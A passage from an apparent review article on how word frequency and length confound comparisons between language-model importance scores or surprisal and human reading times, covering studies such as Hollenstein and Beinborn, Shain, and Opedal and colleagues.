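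In most models, a token's input embedding, the vector that the model looks up for that token, gets no gradient from a training batch in which the token does not occur. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, tracked the embeddings of two open models, Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B, throughout training. Among the 1,000 most frequent words, each encounter changed the embeddings of rarer words more. By the end of training, only the embeddings of the 100 most frequent words had lost all trace of their random starting values. They could not tell whether frequency or grammatical function was responsible, because the most common words are mostly function words.

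In BERT, rarer words also have longer embedding vectors. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, found that the average vector length (norm) was 0.95 for the 100 most frequent words, 1.04 for words up to rank 500, 1.22 up to rank 5,000 and 1.45 for the rarest group.

How this affects an importance score depends on the method. Some methods multiply the gradient by the embedding, and there a norm that is 50% larger raises the score by about 50% if everything else is equal. For plain saliency, the effect should go the other way. BERT adds information about position to each embedding and then immediately rescales the result to a standard size. If a function $g$ ignores the scale of its input, so that $g(cx) = g(x)$ for any positive $c$, its gradient shrinks as the input grows:

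$$\lVert \nabla g(cx) \rVert = \frac{1}{c}\,\lVert \nabla g(x) \rVert$$

An embedding 1.5 times as long would have a gradient two-thirds the size. This relation is only approximate for BERT because of the added position information, but it suggests that the longer embeddings of rare words would lower their saliency. Embedding length is therefore a poor explanation for why rare words have high saliency.

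The pattern in BERT's embeddings does not hold for all models either. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) compares two versions of OLMo-1B early in training. One uses the same embeddings to read and predict tokens, which is called weight tying, and the other uses separate sets. In the untied version, the norms of the input embeddings were nearly all between 0.8 and 1.0, regardless of token frequency. In the tied version, they rose with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then declined.

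Findings also conflict for the vectors that BERT models compute in context. *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (2024) cites a study that found smaller norms for more frequent words in BERT. But *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (2021) reports that rare words are closer to the origin than frequent words in multilingual BERT.

Evidence on gradients is more direct. *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection* (2024) recorded the gradient for each input token during training and found that its aggregate size fell as the token's frequency rose. The proposed explanation is that the gradient is proportional to the token's information content:

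$$\text{gradient size} \approx c \cdot \left(-\log \frac{f}{N}\right)$$

Here $f$ is the number of times the token occurs, $N$ is the total number of tokens and $c$ is a constant. The expression in brackets is unigram surprisal. This formula is an assumption, although the falling gradients were measured. Those measurements were also of the gradient of the training loss, which shrinks when the model confidently predicts the right answer. Hollenstein and Beinborn compute saliency from the gradient of a logit, which need not shrink in that case.

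*Towards Explainability in NLP* (2022) compares the frequency of the 30% of words with the highest saliency to that of all words of the same part of speech. The high-saliency words often had a lower mean frequency, but the results varied between datasets and models, and the medians did not obviously differ. A few extremely common words can change a mean without changing the median, so the difference in means may come from those words alone. The paper concludes that the relationship between frequency and saliency is "not certain".

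Hollenstein and Beinborn found a much clearer relationship. Within sentences, BERT's saliency had a correlation of −0.65 with word frequency in ZuCo and −0.48 in GECO. The two studies are compatible if frequency mostly separates function words from content words, since a comparison within parts of speech removes that distinction. But the studies also used different definitions of saliency and different texts for counting word frequency, so this explanation is tentative.

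For attention, the effect of frequency is well documented, but it is mostly absent from the attention weights themselves. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, start from what an attention mechanism adds up at position *i*:

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

Word *j* contributes the product of its attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ and $f(x_j)$, the word's vector after a learned transformation. If this vector has a small norm, the word contributes little even when its attention weight is high. For example, a word with a weight of 0.6 and a vector of norm 0.5 contributes a vector of norm 0.3, while a word with a weight of 0.3 and a vector of norm 2 contributes one of norm 0.6.

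Kobayashi and colleagues compared the attention weight and the norm of the transformed vector with word frequency rank, where the most common word ranks first, in 992 passages from Wikipedia. The Spearman correlation with rank was 0.75 for the norm but only 0.06 for the attention weight. When they excluded periods, commas and the special tokens that mark the structure of the input, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28. Common words therefore contribute less in BERT mainly because their transformed vectors are shorter, and an importance score based only on attention weights leaves out most of this effect.

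*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) extended the analysis to more of the network, including the direct connection that carries each position's vector forward. It again found that frequent words have less influence than rare ones when BERT mixes information from context.

The scoring method can also produce a preference for certain words. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) compared several methods and found that each favored different words and positions, and that these preferences also varied with the type of model and the random seed. Plain gradients strongly favored the start of a text. Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from an empty input to the actual one, was more even across positions but favored periods over commas.

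Researchers have measured a link between word frequency and scores within sentences, and effects of frequency on embeddings, training gradients and transformed vectors. Nobody appears to have traced every step from a word's rarity in training to its high saliency at test time. Frequency may plausibly cause the high scores, but this is unproven, whereas the effect of adding up token scores follows from arithmetic.

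### How closely readers and models follow length and frequency

Whatever the mechanism, both sides follow length and frequency closely. The table gives average Spearman correlations within sentences. The German and Russian figures come from Morger and colleagues, with a single-language BERT first and multilingual BERT second. The English figures come from Hollenstein and Beinborn and use BERT's saliency.

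| Corpus | Length, readers | Length, model | Frequency, readers | Frequency, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German textbooks | 0.85 | 0.82 / 0.85 | −0.78 | −0.85 / −0.87 |
| Russian sentences | 0.61 | 0.72 / 0.67 | −0.51 | −0.78 / −0.82 |
| English, ZuCo | 0.75 | 0.72 | −0.52 | −0.65 |
| English, GECO | 0.69 | 0.65 | −0.36 | −0.48 |

In every corpus, word frequency is more strongly related to the model's scores than to reading times. Word length is related about equally to both, except in Russian, where it is more strongly related to the scores. In German, the number of letters in a word predicts the order of the reading times at least as well as the best importance scores do, which reach about 0.8.

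The table gives another reason to doubt that vector norms explain the scores. Norms and frequency are related in opposite ways in BERT and multilingual BERT, yet as frequency rises, scores fall to about the same degree in both kinds of model. The comparison is not exact, because the evidence on multilingual BERT concerns vectors in context rather than input embeddings.

Morger and colleagues noticed that scores agreed better with reading times when their correlations with word length and frequency were closer to those of the reading times. Last-layer attention correlated with both properties much less than reading times did, and it agreed poorly with reading times. In Dutch, Russian and the English novel, the scores correlated with frequency considerably more than reading times did, and agreement was lower than in German. Morger and colleagues take this as support for the idea that length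 and frequency help determine how strongly models and readers agree.

The pattern is consistent with a confound, but it would also appear without one. If a score matched the reading times perfectly, for any reason, it would have the same correlation with length as they do. A score that agrees well with reading times must therefore have a similar correlation with length. To test whether length explains the agreement, researchers have to calculate how much agreement it can produce and compare that with the agreement observed.

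### Removing the contribution of length

If length were the only link between readers and a model, and the relationships were linear, the correlation between readers and model would equal the product of their separate correlations with length. For ZuCo, that product is 0.75 × 0.72 = 0.54, compared with an observed 0.68. For GECO, it is 0.69 × 0.65 = 0.45, compared with 0.54. For single-language BERT, the products are about 0.70 in German and 0.44 in Russian, compared with observed correlations of roughly 0.8 and 0.5. In all four cases, length could account for most but not all of the agreement.

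The partial correlation turns the difference into a correlation of its own. It is the correlation left between two variables after one removes the linear contribution of a third from both:

$$r_{RM \cdot L} = \frac{r_{RM} - r_{RL}\, r_{ML}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{RL}^2)(1 - r_{ML}^2)}}$$

*R* is reading time, *M* is the model's score and *L* is word length. The numerator subtracts the correlation that length alone would produce. The denominator rescales the result, because removing the effect of length leaves less variation in *R* and *M*.

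Correcting for length can remove a correlation entirely, as it does for the soup sentence from the beginning. Its reading times and importance scores have a correlation of 0.94 with each other and 0.97 each with length. Since 0.97 × 0.97 is 0.94, the numerator of the partial correlation is zero, and so is the partial correlation. The two rankings still share something apart from length, because both place "soup" above "with", which also has four letters. But they differ on "The" and "was", which have three letters each, and this difference cancels out the similarity.

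For the real data, the formula gives:

$$\text{ZuCo: } \frac{0.68 - 0.75 \times 0.72}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.75^2)(1 - 0.72^2)}} \approx 0.31$$

$$\text{GECO: } \frac{0.54 - 0.69 \times 0.65}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.69^2)(1 - 0.65^2)}} \approx 0.17$$

Most of the agreement disappears. The variation that the two rankings share, measured by squared correlation, drops from 46% to 9% in ZuCo and from 29% to 3% in GECO.

These partial correlations are rough new estimates from the published averages, and Hollenstein and Beinborn did not publish them. The proper calculation, which requires the reading data and the model's scores, applies the formula to each sentence separately and then averages the results. For example, if all three correlations are 0.9 in one sentence and 0.3 in another, the partial correlations are 0.47 and 0.23, with an average of 0.35. Putting the average correlation of 0.6 into the formula gives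 0.38 instead. The error can be larger if the three correlations vary independently from sentence to sentence.

The estimate also covers length only. Removing frequency instead leaves 0.53 in ZuCo and 0.45 in GECO, so length accounts for much more of the agreement than frequency does. Removing both also requires the correlation between length and frequency within sentences. If that correlation is between −0.6 and −0.8, removing both leaves 0.28 to 0.35 in ZuCo and 0.14 to 0.19 in GECO, close to the values for length alone. On these figures, frequency adds little once length is accounted for, at least under a linear correction on ranks.

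### What the remainder could be

Those who think that models and readers weigh the same words can point out that some agreement remains in both corpora. They can also argue that the estimate of this agreement is too low. Letter counts are exact, but reading times are noisy, which weakens their correlations with both the scores and length and makes the partial correlation smaller than it would be with perfect measurements.

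A more fundamental reply is that correcting for length also removes some real agreement about importance. Content words carry most of a sentence's meaning and are longer on average than function words. If readers and a model both gave "coriander" more weight than "the" because it carries more meaning, a correction for length would still treat much of that agreement as spurious. The same applies to frequency. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* points out that discounting common words is an established technique for summarising texts and for building vectors that represent the meaning of a sentence. On this reading, 0.31 and 0.17 are lower limits on the agreement about importance, and the original correlations are upper limits.

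The reply shows that the correction may go too far, but not that the remaining agreement reflects shared importance. Other simple properties, especially word class, could produce it. Brandl and colleagues found weak correlations among nouns or verbs alone, which suggests that word class contributes, although they used attention flow instead of saliency.

In the soup sentence, readers and the model both give "soup" more weight than "with". Both words have four letters, so length cannot be the reason. But "soup" is a noun and "with" is a preposition, and "with" is about 500 times more common, so this pair cannot show whether the agreement reflects meaning, word class or frequency.

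## The view that frequency is part of prediction, tested on reading times

A correction for frequency makes sense only if frequency is separate from what one wants to study. On a third view, frequency is part of what one wants to study, because a reader or a model bases its expectations on word frequency when the context gives little guidance. If both give little weight to "with" because both expected it, their agreement is real, and correcting for frequency removes part of it.

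### Frequency as expectation without context

A word's frequency is an average of its probabilities in context:

$$p(w) = \sum_c p(c)\, p(w \mid c)$$

Here $c$ is a context and $p(c)$ is how often it occurs. After "The soup was seasoned with", the word "coriander" has a probability of about 0.3%. If one context in 5,000 gave the word this probability and it never occurred anywhere else, its frequency would be 0.6 per million, close to the actual 0.9. Anyone who has learned what to expect in each context has therefore also learned how common each word is.

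Wong, Reichle and Veldre (2024), in *Prediction in reading*, describe two theories that build on this idea. In Dennis Norris's Bayesian Reader, frequency sets the odds of a word before the reader has taken in its letters. Suppose a blurred word could be "salt" or "silt", and "salt" is 20 times as common (an invented ratio). The evidence from the letters must favor "silt" by more than 20 to 1 before "silt" becomes more likely, so the reader has to look longer. A sentence about rivers could shift the same odds toward "silt", although Wong and colleagues note that the model doesn't specify the details of this step.

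In the other theory, Roger Levy's version of surprisal theory, a reader assigns probabilities to the possible interpretations of a sentence, and each new word takes effort in proportion to how much it changes those probabilities. Levy calls surprisal a "causal bottleneck" because grammar, meaning and frequency can affect reading time only by making the word more or less probable in its context.

On this account, common function words have short reading times because they carry little information. Hopton and colleagues give "with" a unigram surprisal of 7.1 bits and a contextual surprisal of 2.9 bits in the soup sentence, compared with 18.2 and 13.7 bits for "seasoned".

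If frequency is part of prediction, it is a mediator for readers. It may also be one for models, because training text shapes a model's expectations, which may affect its importance scores. In ZuCo, removing frequency lowered the estimated agreement between BERT's saliency and readers from 0.68 to 0.53, and on this view the lower estimate is a mistake.

Studies of reading times and surprisal can test only the part of this argument about readers. The part about the model needs separate evidence, because an unexpected word may have little influence on the model's predictions and so need not have high saliency.

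### The rival account: retrieval from memory

Many psychologists attribute frequency effects to memory instead. Each encounter with a word strengthens its entry in the mental lexicon, and a stronger entry is easier to retrieve. On this view, prediction from context is a separate process, so a rare word should take extra time to read even when the reader fully expected it.

Shain (2024), in *Word Frequency and Predictability Dissociate in Naturalistic Reading*, illustrates the disagreement with two sentences that can each end in "beer" or "cauldron":

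- She purchased a beer/cauldron.
- She stirred the boiling beer/cauldron.

In the first sentence, "cauldron" seems harder. In the second it seems easier, because the context makes it the more predictable word. Both accounts can explain this reversal. They differ about what happens when the two words are equally predictable, each in a sentence that suits it:

| Comparison | Frequency as part of prediction | Retrieval from memory |
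|---|---|---|
| Both words after "She purchased a" | "Beer" is faster because it is more predictable | "Beer" is faster, partly because it is easier to retrieve |
| Both words after "She stirred the boiling" | "Cauldron" is faster | "Cauldron" is faster if the help from context outweighs its rarity |
| Each word in a context that makes it equally predictable | No difference | "Beer" is faster |

Psychologists have run many experiments of this kind, placing both frequent and rare words in both neutral and predictive sentences. Most found that frequent words kept their advantage in predictive sentences, which supports the retrieval explanation. But these experiments typically had only 20 to 40 participants and 8 to 10 sentences per condition, too few to reliably detect a modest drop in the advantage.

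They also measured predictability by asking people to fill in the next word. With 40 respondents, words with probabilities of 1% and 0.01% will both usually score zero, although their surprisals differ by 6.6 bits. A sentence that seems neutral between "beer" and "cauldron" may therefore still make "beer" far more predictable. Language models can measure such differences for every word of an ordinary text.

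### Tests on ordinary texts

Shain (2019), in *A Large-Scale Study of the Effects of Word Frequency and Predictability*, looked for separate effects of the two in three English corpora: stories, newspaper editorials and sentences from novels. For the stories, participants pressed a button to reveal each word, a method called self-paced reading. The other two corpora contain eye-movement recordings. The surprisals came from a 5-gram model, which estimates a word's probability from the four words before it, and had correlations of −0.73 to −0.78 with log frequency.

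Shain fitted regressions to about half of the data and tested their predictions on the rest. With the corpora pooled, adding surprisal to frequency improved the predictions (p = 0.0001), but adding frequency to surprisal did not (p = 0.15). This would be expected if frequency affects reading times only through how predictable a word is. In the editorials (the Dundee corpus), however, adding either measure to the other did not clearly improve the predictions. Shain also warned that a negative result cannot prove that an effect is absent.

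Goodkind and Bicknell (2021), in *Local word statistics affect reading times independently of surprisal*, found a frequency effect beyond surprisal in the Dundee corpus. They took surprisal from a stronger language model, which combined a neural network with a 5-gram model. To check whether frequency was only correcting this model's errors, they mixed its log probabilities with those of a pure frequency model and measured how well each mixture predicted the text. The best mixture gave frequency a weight of 2%. In the regression on reading times, frequency had a coefficient of −12.40 and surprisal had one with an absolute value of 3.05, which implies a weight of 80% for frequency. Readers were therefore far more sensitive to frequency than an ideal predictor of the text would be.

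Shain's 2024 study used much more data and better estimates, and it reversed the earlier result:

| | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 3 corpora, about 1.2 million observations | 6 datasets, over 2.2 million observations |
| Tasks | Eye-tracking and self-paced reading | The same, plus a task in which readers choose each next word |
| Source of surprisal | 5-gram model, four words of context | GPT-2, up to 1,024 tokens of context |
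| Source of frequency | Gigaword 3 | 6.5 billion words resembling GPT-2's training text |
| Regression | Continuous-time, with linear and additive effects | Continuous-time, with nonlinear effects and interactions |
| Frequency beyond surprisal | Not detected | Detected overall and in 10 of 11 comparisons |

Both regressions estimated how the effect of each word fades over continuous time, because a difficult word can slow readers down on the words that follow. The 2019 method assumed that each predictor has a linear effect on reading time and that these effects add up. The 2024 method used a neural network to learn the shape of the effects from the data. It also allowed the effects to interact, to change over the course of a text, and to alter the spread of reading times as well as the average.

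With this method, frequency and surprisal each improved predictions of reading times on new data beyond what the other provided. Their effects were also additive, since a rare word took about the same extra time to read whether or not the context made it predictable. The interaction between them was significant in only one of 11 comparisons, and it was weak there.

Shain considers the 2024 result more trustworthy, and its larger dataset and weaker assumptions support that judgment. But the two studies differ in their data, estimates and regression, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most.

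The model used to compute surprisal probably contributed. When a 5-gram model has not seen a phrase before, it falls back on shorter sequences and eventually on single words. Its surprisal therefore already reflects word frequency to a large extent, which leaves less for a separate frequency predictor to explain. More powerful language models seem to have made frequency more useful, although Shain had argued in 2019 that this was unlikely. *Word Frequency Modulates the Effects of Model Size and Training Data Amount* (Oh and Schuler, 2025) also found that frequency added more when the surprisals came from larger models trained on more text.

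### Imperfect memory for context

The 2024 result rules out the simplest form of the prediction view, in which frequency should explain nothing beyond surprisal from a good language model. Shain found that frequency and surprisal effects were both strongest on the current word and faded at a similar rate, over roughly half a second to a second. One possible defense of the view, that readers start from frequency and take context into account only a moment later, predicts instead that frequency effects should peak earlier than surprisal effects.

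A revised version of the view starts from the fact that people forget some of what they have read, whereas GPT-2 has exact access to hundreds of earlier words. Readers who have partly lost the context rely more on recent words and on how common each word is. GPT-2's surprisal therefore overestimates how much context influences their expectations, while frequency doesn't reflect context at all. Combining the two approximates those expectations better than either does alone. Frequency would then have its own coefficient in a regression even if retrieval played no part.

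On this version, measures that use an intermediate amount of context, such as bigram surprisal, which uses only the previous word, should also help predict reading times. If frequency instead reflects retrieval and surprisal reflects prediction, there is no particular reason for a third measure to add anything.

Shain found that bigram surprisal improved predictions beyond frequency and GPT-2 surprisal when all datasets were combined, but the improvement was not significant in most individual datasets. Goodkind and Bicknell had also found effects of the one and two preceding words in the Dundee corpus. The evidence leans toward imperfect memory as the explanation, but a direct test would need a language model that forgets as people do.

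### Dividing explained variance between frequency and context

The studies above test whether each predictor adds anything to the other. *On the Role of Context in Reading Time Prediction* (Opedal, Chodroff and colleagues, 2024) examines how much of the variation in reading times is due to context, and shows that surprisal is a poor measure for this purpose.

They start from a different way of measuring a word's relation to its context. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares a word's probability in context with its probability in general:

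$$\text{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{p(w \mid c)}{p(w)} = s_{\text{unigram}}(w) - s_{\text{context}}(w, c)$$

A positive value means that the context makes the word more likely than usual. The figures that Hopton and colleagues give for the soup sentence, with word frequencies from wordfreq, show how the measures are related:

| Word | Unigram surprisal | Contextual surprisal | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
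| was | 7.24 | 6.77 | 0.47 |
| with | 7.14 | 2.89 | 4.25 |
| salt | 14.62 | 2.96 | 11.66 |
| coriander | 20.10 | 8.58 | 11.52 |

The context makes "salt" and "coriander" each about 3,000 times more likely than usual. Their pointwise mutual information (PMI) with the context is therefore almost equal, but their contextual surprisals differ by 5.6 bits.

Because PMI is the difference between the other two quantities, a linear regression that already contains frequency fits exactly as well with PMI as with surprisal. If $r$ is the predicted reading time and $a$, $b$ and $d$ are the coefficients, then:

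$$r = a + b\, s_{\text{unigram}} + d\, s_{\text{context}} = a + (b + d)\, s_{\text{unigram}} - d\, \text{PMI}$$

Suppose each bit of unigram surprisal adds 10 milliseconds to reading time and each bit of contextual surprisal adds 5. Leaving out the constant $a$, the predicted time for "coriander" is 10 × 20.10 + 5 × 8.58 = 243.9 milliseconds. Replacing contextual surprisal with PMI gives 15 × 20.10 − 5 × 11.52, which is also 243.9. The predictions are identical, but the coefficient for frequency rises from 10 to 15.

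The size of a frequency effect therefore depends on which measure of context is in the regression. If reading time depended on surprisal alone, at 5 milliseconds per bit, a regression with frequency and surprisal would give frequency a coefficient of zero, while a regression with frequency and PMI would give it a coefficient of 5. Evidence for surprisal theory from linear regressions that include frequency is equally good evidence for a theory based on PMI.

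Neither measure isolates context, either. In the reading data that Opedal and colleagues used, unigram surprisal had a correlation of 0.57 with contextual surprisal and 0.52 with PMI. To remove the overlap, they subtracted from each word's surprisal the part that its frequency predicts:

$$s_{\text{orth}} = s_{\text{context}} - \frac{\text{Cov}(s_{\text{context}},\, s_{\text{unigram}})}{\text{Var}(s_{\text{unigram}})}\, s_{\text{unigram}}$$

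Orthogonalized surprisal is contextual surprisal minus a fraction of unigram surprisal, with both measured from their means. It is called orthogonalized because the subtraction projects surprisal onto the directions at right angles to frequency. When both variables are in standard deviations, the fraction equals their correlation, 0.57. For a word whose unigram surprisal is 2 standard deviations above average, frequency therefore predicts a contextual surprisal 1.14 above average. If the actual value is 1.5, the orthogonalized surprisal is 0.36, so the word is only slightly more surprising than expected for such a rare word.

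Opedal and colleagues then compared how much variance each predictor explains, using a method called LMG, named after Lindeman, Merenda and Gold. When two predictors overlap, the one added to a regression first is credited with all the variance they share. LMG therefore adds the predictors in every possible order and averages each one's contribution.

An invented example shows the effect of these choices. Suppose reading time correlates at 0.50 with frequency (as unigram surprisal) and at 0.40 with surprisal, and the two predictors correlate at 0.57 with each other. Together they explain 27% of the variance in reading time. Frequency explains 25% if it enters first and 11% if it enters second, while surprisal explains 16% if it enters first and 2% if it enters second.

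| Treatment of the shared 14% | Frequency | Surprisal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split equally (LMG with the original predictors) | 18% | 9% | 27% |
| All to frequency (orthogonalized surprisal) | 25% | 2% | 27% |
| All to surprisal (orthogonalized frequency) | 11% | 16% | 27% |

All three rows are based on the same data and predictions, but surprisal's contribution ranges from 2% to 16%, and which predictor looks more important depends on the row.

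### Results in 11 languages

For real data, Opedal and colleagues used gaze durations from MECO, a collection of recordings of people reading 12 encyclopedia-style articles with matched content in different languages. They used data for 11 languages (Dutch, English, Finnish, German, Greek, Hebrew, Italian, Korean, Russian, Spanish and Turkish), with 32 to 54 readers each. They took surprisals from mGPT. Their regressions also included word length and the same properties of the previous word.

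The regressions explained between 25% and 45% of the variance in gaze duration in every language except Korean. Orthogonalized surprisal accounted for a small proportion of that variance in every language, much less than ordinary surprisal did. PMI fell between the two in most languages. Opedal and colleagues conclude that earlier studies may have overstated the role of context.

That conclusion depends partly on giving all of the shared variance to frequency, so they also ran the reverse analysis, leaving surprisal as it was and removing from frequency everything that surprisal could predict. Frequency still explained more variance than surprisal in most of the languages. This is stronger evidence than the original comparison, because the reverse analysis can change which predictor explains more, as it did in the invented example.

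Word length complicates the comparison between frequency and context, however. In the regressions with orthogonalized surprisal, Opedal and colleagues also removed from length everything that frequency could predict, so they attributed to frequency the variance it shares with length as well as the variance it shares with surprisal. In the regressions with ordinary surprisal and PMI, they left length unchanged, and it explained more variance than either frequency or context. The published results of the reverse analysis show only frequency and surprisal. If that regression left out length, part of frequency's lead may come from rare words tending to be long.

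Residualization replaces a predictor with the part of it that another predictor cannot explain. Critics point out that the effect on coefficients is confusing, because the altered predictor keeps its coefficient while the untouched predictor's coefficient changes. Opedal and colleagues reply that explained variance is a better measure of importance than a coefficient, and that they intended to assign the shared variance to frequency. The reply is sound, but it also means that the method only carries out a decision about the shared variance and cannot justify it.

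Hopton and colleagues later made a stricter comparison, reanalyzing the same 11 languages with both kinds of surprisal taken from mGPT. Frequency again predicted gaze duration better than contextual surprisal did.

### How much context the effect needs

*From Exposure to Expectation* (Portillo López, 2026) tested for even a small contribution from context, using 46,442 total reading times from 45 Chilean readers of Spanish. The regression included word length, frequency and a separate baseline for each word. These baselines absorb lasting differences between words, so the surprisal effect comes partly from comparing the same word in more and less predictable contexts, where its length and frequency are constant.

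Reading time increased by about 1.3% for each additional bit of surprisal and about 5.6% for each additional letter, and decreased by about 3% for each tenfold increase in frequency. When the predictors were measured in standard deviations, length had the largest effect (0.27), followed by surprisal (0.087) and frequency (−0.066). When word frequencies came from film subtitles instead of a general database, surprisal and frequency had effects of nearly equal size.

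Portillo López then gave mGPT less and less of the preceding text:

| Context available to the model | Standardized effect of surprisal |
|---|---|
| Whole preceding passage | 0.087 |
| Last 20 words | 0.073 |
| Last 10 words | 0.062 |
| Last 5 words | 0.057 |
| Last 3 words | 0.050 |

The steady decline suggests that readers use information from well before the last few words, which frequency cannot supply. Yet three words of context preserve more than half of the effect. Imperfect memory would produce this pattern of strong influence from nearby words and weaker influence from distant ones.

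In a companion study of 225 Spanish nouns, a word's frequency in speech to children correlated at −0.59 with the age at which children learn it. Surprisal added at most 1.1% to the variance that frequency and length explained. Frequency therefore tracks the growth of word knowledge in a way that predictability in a particular sentence does not. This fits the idea that repeated encounters strengthen memory for a word, although the age at which children learn a word does not measure how quickly adults retrieve it.

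### Why regression cannot assign the shared variance

The effects of frequency and surprisal on reading times overlap because rare words also tend to be unexpected in context. A regression can measure what each predictor explains that the other doesn't, and what both explain. The regression fits equally well whichever predictor the shared part is assigned to, so the fit cannot show which one it belongs to.

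At least three causal structures could produce the same overlap. Frequency could influence expectations, which then influence reading time, or frequency and surprisal could both be imperfect measures of readers' actual expectations. In both cases, the shared variance belongs to prediction. Alternatively, frequency could speed up retrieval and happen to correlate with predictability, in which case the shared variance belongs at least partly to retrieval.

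Even if frequency predicts reading times beyond what surprisal explains, it may not have an effect separate from prediction. Suppose only a reader's true expectation affects reading time, with a correlation of 0.5. Language-model surprisal has a correlation of 0.8 with that expectation and frequency has one of 0.6, with independent errors. A regression on both then gives surprisal a standardized coefficient of 0.33 and frequency one of 0.14. Frequency appears to have a separate effect, although in this example it predicts reading time only because it correlates with the reader's expectation. More data would make the estimate of 0.14 more precise, but it would still be misleading as evidence of a separate effect.

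The findings of Shain and of Goodkind and Bicknell establish that language-model surprisal does not capture everything that frequency contributes to reading times, but the remainder could still be part of prediction. Goodkind and Bicknell's mixing test shows that frequency is not making up for a model's poor prediction of text, but even a model that predicts text very well can make predictions that differ from readers' expectations.

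The fit of a regression cannot show whether to remove frequency from a comparison with importance scores, so that choice has to depend on the research question.

### Why length is a clearer confound

Most of the effect of length cannot be defended as part of prediction in the same way. Length slows readers largely because of the limits of eyesight, and it can affect a text-only model's scores only through related properties. In the 11 languages, Opedal and colleagues found that length still explained about 7% to 12% of the variance in gaze duration after they removed everything it shares with frequency. They suggest that the reason could be the time readers need to make several eye movements within a long word.

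But length and frequency also overlap, which affects how much agreement remains between models and readers. The following estimates use Hollenstein and Beinborn's published averages for BERT's saliency and assume a correlation of −0.7 between length and frequency within sentences. They are as rough as the earlier partial correlations.

| What the correction removes | ZuCo | GECO |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.68 | 0.54 |
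| Only the part of length unrelated to frequency | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| All of length | 0.31 | 0.17 |

The middle row leaves everything connected with frequency in place, so those who count frequency as part of prediction might prefer it. But it also keeps accidental agreement that a correction should remove, as when readers spend longer on "coriander" because it is long and the model gives it a high score because it is rare. Removing all of the effect of length takes out too much, because rare words are usually long and some of the agreement that comes from frequency itself is lost as well.

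Which estimate is better depends on how much of the extra reading time on long, rare words is due to their length. "Coriander" has five more letters than "soup" and is about 16 times rarer. Using Portillo López's Spanish coefficients as a rough guide, the extra letters would add about 31% to the reading time of "coriander" and its rarity about 4%. If the rarity also raised its surprisal by the full 4 bits, that would add another 5%. Length would still account for most of the difference, which favors the estimates in the bottom row.

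## Whether a closer fit to readers reflects context or frequency

If surprisal from one language model predicts reading times better than surprisal from another, the first model may have more human-like expectations, or its surprisal may only be closer to word frequency, which also predicts reading times. The same two explanations are possible for importance scores. BERT's scores fit readers more closely than those of RoBERTa, which had more training, and Llama 2's fit more closely than Llama 3's, but neither comparison controlled for frequency. Most research on this question uses surprisal, which has the same definition for every model that predicts the next word.

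### Smaller models fit readers better

Researchers usually measure fit by starting with a regression that includes word length, frequency and similar properties. They then add a model's surprisal and record how much the predictions of reading times improve. In early studies, models that predicted text better also predicted reading times better. Oh and Linzen (2026) recount in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that this relation reversed from about 2022. In *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024) found that the smallest GPT-2 fit six English datasets significantly better than GPT-3, which has over 1,000 times as many parameters.

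Larger models might fit reading times less well because they have memorised the test texts, most of which are available online. Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, tested this by training three models, with 28, 70 and 162 million parameters, on text that shared no run of more than 11 tokens with any of five reading corpora. The smaller models still fit better in all five. When the researchers trained the models on the reading corpora themselves, the fit of the larger ones worsened more. Memorising the texts would therefore exaggerate the smaller models' advantage, but it is not the cause.

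### The rarest fifth of words

Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, asked which words are responsible. They computed surprisal with 25 models from four families (GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT and Pythia), ranging from 70 million to 66 billion parameters. Their reading times came from four English corpora. Natural Stories contains self-paced reading times from 181 people, while Dundee, GECO and Provo (a set of short passages) contain eye-tracking data. The analysis had three steps:

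1. For each model, they fitted a regression that predicts reading time from the model's surprisal, word length, position in the sentence and unigram surprisal, with two further predictors for eye movements.
2. They subtracted the predicted reading times from the actual ones to find the errors.
3. They sorted the words into fifths by frequency and averaged the squared errors within each fifth.

Smaller models generally produced smaller errors. In all four corpora, this advantage was greatest for the rarest fifth of words. Larger models predict these words much better, which lowers their surprisal, so the regression underestimates how long people take to read them.

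The errors on more common words have a different cause, which an invented example shows:

| Word | Readers' extra time | Small model's surprisal | Large model's surprisal | Extra time predicted from the large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 30 ms | 3 bits | 3 bits | 25 ms |
| Fairly rare | 80 ms | 8 bits | 7 bits | 92 ms |
| Very rare | 150 ms | 15 bits | 10 bits | 143 ms |

The small model's surprisal fits these times perfectly at 10 milliseconds per bit. The large model's values are closer together, so the best-fitting straight line is steeper, at about 17 milliseconds per bit. That line still predicts too little time for the very rare word, and now too much for the fairly rare one.

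To find out how larger models predict rare words so well, Oh and colleagues gave the Pythia models only the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens of context. Surprisal rose more in the larger models, which shows that they had made more use of distant words. But even with nine tokens, the larger models predicted rare words better than the smaller ones did, so they had also learned stronger associations between nearby words.

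### What a control for frequency rules out

Oh and colleagues conclude that smaller models fit reading times better because their surprisal implicitly captures word frequency. But their regressions already included frequency, which rules out the simplest version of this explanation. If the small model's surprisal were the large model's surprisal plus a fixed multiple of unigram surprisal, both models would fit equally well, for the same reason that surprisal and PMI do. The small models' advantage must therefore come from something that a linear frequency term does not capture.

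Small models' surprisal could fit reading times more closely because of word frequency, even with frequency included as a predictor. Reading time might rise more steeply among the rarest words than a linear frequency predictor allows, or the word counts might not match how often the readers had encountered each word. In either case, a small model's surprisal could capture frequency effects that the predictor misses. Alternatively, small models' predictions in context may be closer to readers' expectations.

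### How frequency learning unfolds during training

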